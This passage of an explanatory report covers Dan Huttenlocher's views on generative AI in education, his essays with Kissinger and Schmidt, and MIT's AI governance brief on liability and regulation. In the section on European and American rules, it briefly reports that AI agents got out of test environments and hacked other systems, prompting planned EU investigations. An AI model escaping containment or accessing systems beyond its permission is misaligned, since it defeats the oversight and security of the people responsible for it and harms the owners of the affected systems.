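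The panel also suggested that when AI can easily do a task, teachers should move students on to harder work, such as evaluating and combining ideas. That seems right for many adults but riskier for beginners, for the reason Reich gave when he compared AI to calculators.

Students wanted clearer rules for using generative AI. In Summify's *GenAI + Education Reinvent Learning*, the graduate student Rachael Harkavy describes struggling to use ChatGPT on case studies without losing the learning they were meant to provide. David Koplow, an MIT senior with dyslexia, compared generative AI to text-to-speech software, which had opened up material that was hard for him to read. Anjali Sastry of MIT Open Learning pointed out that an AI tutor is no use to someone without a suitable device or an internet connection. She said getting the world's learners online would cost a billion dollars a day.

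The most ambitious proposal was a "personal Socrates" for every student, described in Summify's *GenAI + Education Moonshot*. This AI tutor would know what a student was working on and ask probing questions instead of giving answers. Speakers in the same session said that a few private companies control the underlying models and could change them arbitrarily, which would be a serious weakness in a tool schools relied on daily.

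Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 (about 3%) could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them. This is consistent with Stanford SCALE's findings on complete answers and gives some support to a tutor that holds back the answer.

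But neither kind of use helped consistently. The finding that explanations worked better than finished answers also doesn't show that an AI tutor works better than a teacher, a textbook or a classmate. A school needs that comparison before it buys an AI tutor.

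## What Huttenlocher said about promise, risk and the role of universities

Huttenlocher spoke and wrote about generative AI throughout 2023. In February he published an essay on ChatGPT with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. He addressed the Economic Club of New York (2023) on 3 May, and MIT Technology Review's *Meeting the AI Moment* (2023) lists a session he led on 14 June. Later that month the MIT AI Hardware Program (2023) publicized a Harvard podcast in which he discussed how governments could use generative AI and what standards would make it safe. The policy brief followed in November. The essay and the brief are his most detailed statements that year, but he wrote both with other people, so some of the views in them may not be his own.

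### A different form of intelligence

On CNBC's *Squawk on the Street*, Huttenlocher called generative AI "the first tech that can create humanlike expression," according to MIT News. He presumably meant generative AI in general rather than ChatGPT specifically, since GPT-3 was writing fluent English two years before ChatGPT came out. The claim is about what the machine produces, not what goes on inside it, so it covers a program that writes a moving condolence letter without having lost anyone.

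Huttenlocher had already made a broader argument in *The Age of AI*, published with Kissinger and Schmidt in November 2021. According to Zewe's (2022) *Dan Huttenlocher ponders our human future in an age of artificial intelligence*, he had met Schmidt while Cornell Tech was renting space in Google's New York building, and Schmidt was separately discussing AI with Kissinger. The three argue that people have always relied on their own reason to understand the world, and that AI will "challenge the primacy of human reason," as they wrote in The Wall Street Journal's *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*. Machines can now reach useful results by methods that people did not use and may be unable to follow. One of the book's examples is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with a model trained to predict which molecules would kill bacteria. The three did not claim to know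 where this would lead. They wanted a much wider public discussion, and in the Journal essay they proposed a US commission of thinkers from many fields, according to MIT News.

The three applied this argument to language models in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They compared generative AI to the printing press, which spread knowledge that readers could test and retrace step by step. ChatGPT gives a polished answer without the steps or sources. AI could therefore increase people's knowledge without increasing their understanding. They still expected AI and human reason together to discover more than human reason alone, and thought breakthroughs on old scientific problems had become probable.

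The mathematical results of 2026 bear out that forecast but fit the rest of the argument less well. The authors expected that people would need "entirely different methods" to justify what generative AI told them, but the main Poincaré result rests on a machine-checked proof, and proof is a very traditional standard. Understanding may still lag behind, because a correct proof can be too long or strange for mathematicians to learn much from. Most answers outside mathematics don't come with a proof.

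The essay's practical warnings have aged well. Huttenlocher and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One was a real title with the wrong date, and the other five were convincing but made up. They worried that fluent answers would strengthen "automation bias," people's tendency to trust a computer too much, and that critical thinking and writing skills might decline. They also predicted that commercial motives would outweigh long-range thinking for the foreseeable future, which is striking because Huttenlocher was on Amazon's board at the time.

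Other passages are much weaker. The authors say that in quantum theory observation creates reality, and they suggest that fast machine observers might therefore change it. But a measurement in quantum physics is a physical interaction, and the theory gives AI no special role in it. They also write that none of the technology's creators are addressing the problems it will create, although the same essay mentions OpenAI's efforts to curb inappropriate answers and its interest in watermarks.

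Their main remedy was for people to learn to question AI's answers. They thought strong cultural norms, more than legal enforcement, would have to limit society's reliance on machines as judges of what is true.

### The policy brief

In *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance*, Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston (2023) proposed a way for the United States to oversee AI while keeping its lead in the technology. They circulated a draft on 26 September and dated the public version 28 November. A committee of 13 scholars, including the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, advised them.

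The first step is to apply existing law. A rule that covers an activity done without AI should also cover it when a company or government does it with AI. MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI* gives the example of medicine. Impersonating a doctor is already illegal, so it should also be illegal for an AI system to make diagnoses while posing as a doctor. This approach covers many dangerous uses quickly, because legislators have already written rules for fields such as medicine and finance. Huttenlocher told MIT EECS that this was "the practical approach," though he did not think it was sufficient. MIT News reports that he had made a similar point earlier at the Aspen Ideas Festival, saying that weighing risk against reward "tends to be domain specific."

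Some laws are difficult to apply to AI because they depend on intent. A prosecutor who alleges fraud, for example, has to show that someone meant to deceive. Huttenlocher and his co-authors point out that AI has no intentions, though its developers and users may. They leave the problem unsolved.

Next, providers should state what a system is for before they release it. A stated purpose shows which regulator is responsible and gives customers something to hold the provider to. The paper leaves open whether agencies should define in advance what counts as an adequate statement or courts should decide case by case.

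Someone then has to check that the system does what its provider claims. An audit before release can catch problems early, but the test data may differ from the data the system handles in use. An audit after release can use real cases but may require confidential records. Because auditors can hide or invent problems, the paper calls for public standards. These could come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology or a nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

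They then turn to a new federal agency, which would deal only with what existing regulators and audits could not, and they want its scope to be as narrow as possible. Much of the detailed work could go to a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under government oversight, as FINRA does for American brokers. Huttenlocher told MIT EECS that such bodies "are not handing over the keys to the store," since the government charters and oversees them.

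That depends on how strong the overseer is. People from the industry know the technology, but their employers benefit from lenient rules. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a large agency with its own experts and the power to reject FINRA's rules. A deliberately narrow AI agency might struggle to provide that kind of oversight.

The authors would go beyond existing law where AI lets people do things that were previously impractical, such as surveillance or convincing fakes on a huge scale. For example, they would require AI-made images to carry both a visible label and a mark that machines can detect.

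### Who is liable in an AI stack

Many services consist of AI systems built on top of one another, which the brief calls an AI stack. Its example is hiring. Suppose a software company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose model like GPT-4, and an employer buys it. The table applies the brief's principles to three ways this could go wrong.

| What happens | Who is responsible |
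|---|---|
| The tool unlawfully marks down older applicants, and the model's developer had made no promises about hiring | The software company and the employer |
| The same thing happens, but the developer had guaranteed that the model would not do this | The software company and the employer first, with the developer possibly sharing responsibility |
| The employer uses the tool to choose whom to fire, against clear instructions | The employer, but only if the software company can show that it meets the test for misuse |

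The second case shows why contracts matter so much to this plan. The software company is supposed to ask how the model handles job applications and obtain an enforceable guarantee, but a developer with millions of customers can simply refuse a small firm's request. The brief acknowledges that its approach only works if buyers can make effective demands, but it doesn't explain how to give them that power. Without it, most of the liability stays with the companies nearest the customer. That would suit sellers of general-purpose models, including Amazon, although other parts of the brief would place new duties on them.

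The authors apply what they call the "fork in the toaster" test to the third case. A person who sticks a fork in a toaster can't reasonably blame the manufacturer if people generally understand toasters and the dangers of electricity. Few people understand AI that well yet, so the authors put the burden on the provider. To escape responsibility, the provider would usually have to show that the user should have known better and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse.

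This test is demanding, perhaps more so than the authors intended. A toaster manufacturer can easily foresee that someone will stick a fork in a toaster. If a provider has to show that misuse was both unforeseeable and unpreventable, the manufacturer would be held responsible in the case the test is named after. The test makes more sense if a provider can also escape responsibility for misuse that it foresaw but had no reasonable way to prevent.

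### Systems without a single purpose

Stating a purpose works well for a hiring tool but badly for ChatGPT, which people use for recipes, legal questions and computer code. If regulators need a purpose to know which rules apply, the framework could fail to cover the most widely used AI systems.

Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston accept that these providers cannot list every intended use. They offer several substitutes:

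- The government could make providers disclose whether they intend particular uses, such as giving medical advice, and build guardrails against uses they do not intend.
- Courts or legislators could impose heavier liability for harm that a provider could have foreseen but did not guard against or clearly warn about. Pages of small print would not count as a warning.
- Providers might have to monitor how people use their systems, as drug companies often have to track the effects of medicines already on sale.
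- New systems might have to go through a pilot before wide release.

Together, these measures are reasonable for chatbots that a company runs on its own computers. The first two deal with dangers someone has already thought of, while monitoring and pilots can reveal others. They work less well once people can download a model, because the developer can no longer see how they use it or reliably withdraw it. The authors want open-source developers to follow the same practices as commercial ones, but acknowledge that users can bypass the guardrails and that distribution is harder to control.

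One of four companion briefs listed in the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs* looks at this problem more closely. In it, Yoon Kim, Jacob Andreas and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that rules should take into account how general and how widely available a language model is, according to Brown's *MIT experts recommend policies for safe, effective use of AI*. The other three cover AI that makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them, labels for AI-made content, and schools.

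### European and American rules by late 2026

The brief contrasted its approach with the European Union's, which was to write a new law for AI. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches duties to the riskier ones. When MIT announced the briefs, European negotiators were still arguing about general-purpose models, for which they eventually wrote separate rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

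The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. This is a hard case for the MIT framework because providers would state a system's purpose before deployment, and these systems were still being tested. Existing law covers hacking, but the main US computer-crime statute generally requires intentional access, which raises the problem of intent again. European law may also have a gap, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers such tests.

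American policy has been less stable. President Biden signed an executive order on AI a month before the brief came out, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, whereas the MIT authors had suggested that states might try different approaches.

Lawsuits are now testing liability, the other half of their plan. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A state could make the same accusation about almost any product, so these suits should help show how far existing law applies to AI.

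### The case for university research

Huttenlocher told MIT EECS that universities have an important role because of their expertise in both technology and how it interacts with society. He thought the country would need "policymakers who think about social systems and technology together." He also said MIT had taken service to the nation and the world seriously for many decades. In the brief, he and his co-authors called for more government funding of public research on making AI beneficial, especially research on large systems such as language models. They expected regulation to encourage private research too, as it had for safer and cleaner cars.

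MIT would be an obvious candidate for that money, and Huttenlocher runs the part of MIT most likely to receive it, so his word alone isn't good evidence for the claim. The same is true of his college, whose 2026 MIT News article *MIT welcomes David Siegel* describes a "critical resource gap" between academic laboratories and the most advanced AI. Siegel founded a nonprofit to narrow that gap and co-chairs the college's external advisory committee.

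The argument has some support apart from MIT's own view of its role. Companies have a commercial interest in what research finds about their products, and outsiders need people and computing power to check their claims. But these are reasons to support independent research in general, which is also done outside universities by groups such as METR, which ran the studies of experienced programmers. The brief doesn't include a sum or explain why the money should go to universities instead of groups like METR or government laboratories.

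The committee is a small test of Huttenlocher's claim about expertise, because it brought together the mix he recommended of computer scientists, economists and a political scientist. Much of the brief concerns liability, contracts and regulation, but it lists no law post for any of its 16 authors and advisers, and MIT has no law school. This may help explain why the brief is clearer about how AI systems fit together than about intent or the bargaining power of small companies.

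### Teaching and the curriculum

Huttenlocher seems to have said little in 2023 and 2024 about how generative AI should change teaching. His main comments are in the joint essay on ChatGPT, where he, Kissinger and Schmidt suggested that students might learn faster and more individually by questioning an AI system, and that teachers should show them how to do so responsibly. In 2022, he had told Zewe that computing needed to be part of courses in every field, which the college was pursuing through shared classes called the Common Ground.

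He was more specific in April 2026 at EmTech AI, a conference run by MIT Technology Review (2026). He distinguished teaching students about AI, which he wanted in every discipline, from using AI to teach. He compared banning AI in teaching to the bans on programmable calculators he remembered from his youth. He said teachers might need to "pause a little bit" while they worked out how to guide students, because AI could either wreck or improve students' ability to learn.

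Reich had used calculators to make nearly the opposite point, that children should learn arithmetic before they get one. The two positions are compatible if Huttenlocher was thinking of university students, who have usually learned the basics. The analogy doesn't settle much by itself, though, because a calculator can't write a whole assignment the way generative AI can.

In September 2026 Huttenlocher told Diehl that the college wanted to reach more students by training their instructors. Its first workshop had brought in 19 participants from seven other institutions. Other people were mainly responsible for MIT's own rules on AI in the classroom. According to MIT, the chancellor, the provost and the chair of the faculty asked a committee in January 2026 to propose a policy.

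### Agents and human judgment, 2025–2026

Huttenlocher has changed his view of what AI can do in practice more than his view of what it is. At the MIT AI Conference on 1 April 2025, he said that generative models were "not so great at being agents," meaning systems that carry out tasks instead of only producing text or images. PYMNTS's *MIT's Dean of Computing* (2025) reports that he blamed the training methods of the time. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

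A year after that speech, at EmTech AI, he said that AI had completely transformed programming. He described six good engineers doing in a few weeks what might once have taken a team of 50 many months. The wider studies by Demirer and by Chen and Stratton found much smaller gains in finished software, so his example mostly shows what strong teams can do when they use the tools well.

His basic position stayed the same. When he was asked at EmTech what he would change in *The Age of AI*, he said "very little," apart from adding examples. He still considered AI a different form of intelligence, one that can appear to follow moral judgment but lacks human experience and the personal relationships that shape people's decisions. In 2025 he had said that he didn't think AI would ever reason as humans do, and that he was therefore "very skeptical of standalone AI systems." He preferred systems designed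 to work with people. He again stressed that it is important to know where AI falls short at an MIT forum on 12 May 2026, which MIT News reported in *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*.

Human and machine intelligence may make different mistakes, which lets each catch the other's. But a person can also overrule a better machine or accept a bad answer from it, as Huttenlocher and his co-authors had warned when they wrote about automation bias. The difference between the two kinds of intelligence is therefore not enough reason to prefer collaboration. Whether a doctor with an AI system does better than either alone has to be measured for each kind of task. Huttenlocher acknowledged at EmTech that researchers find it hard even to frame such a test, and he wanted much more work on it.
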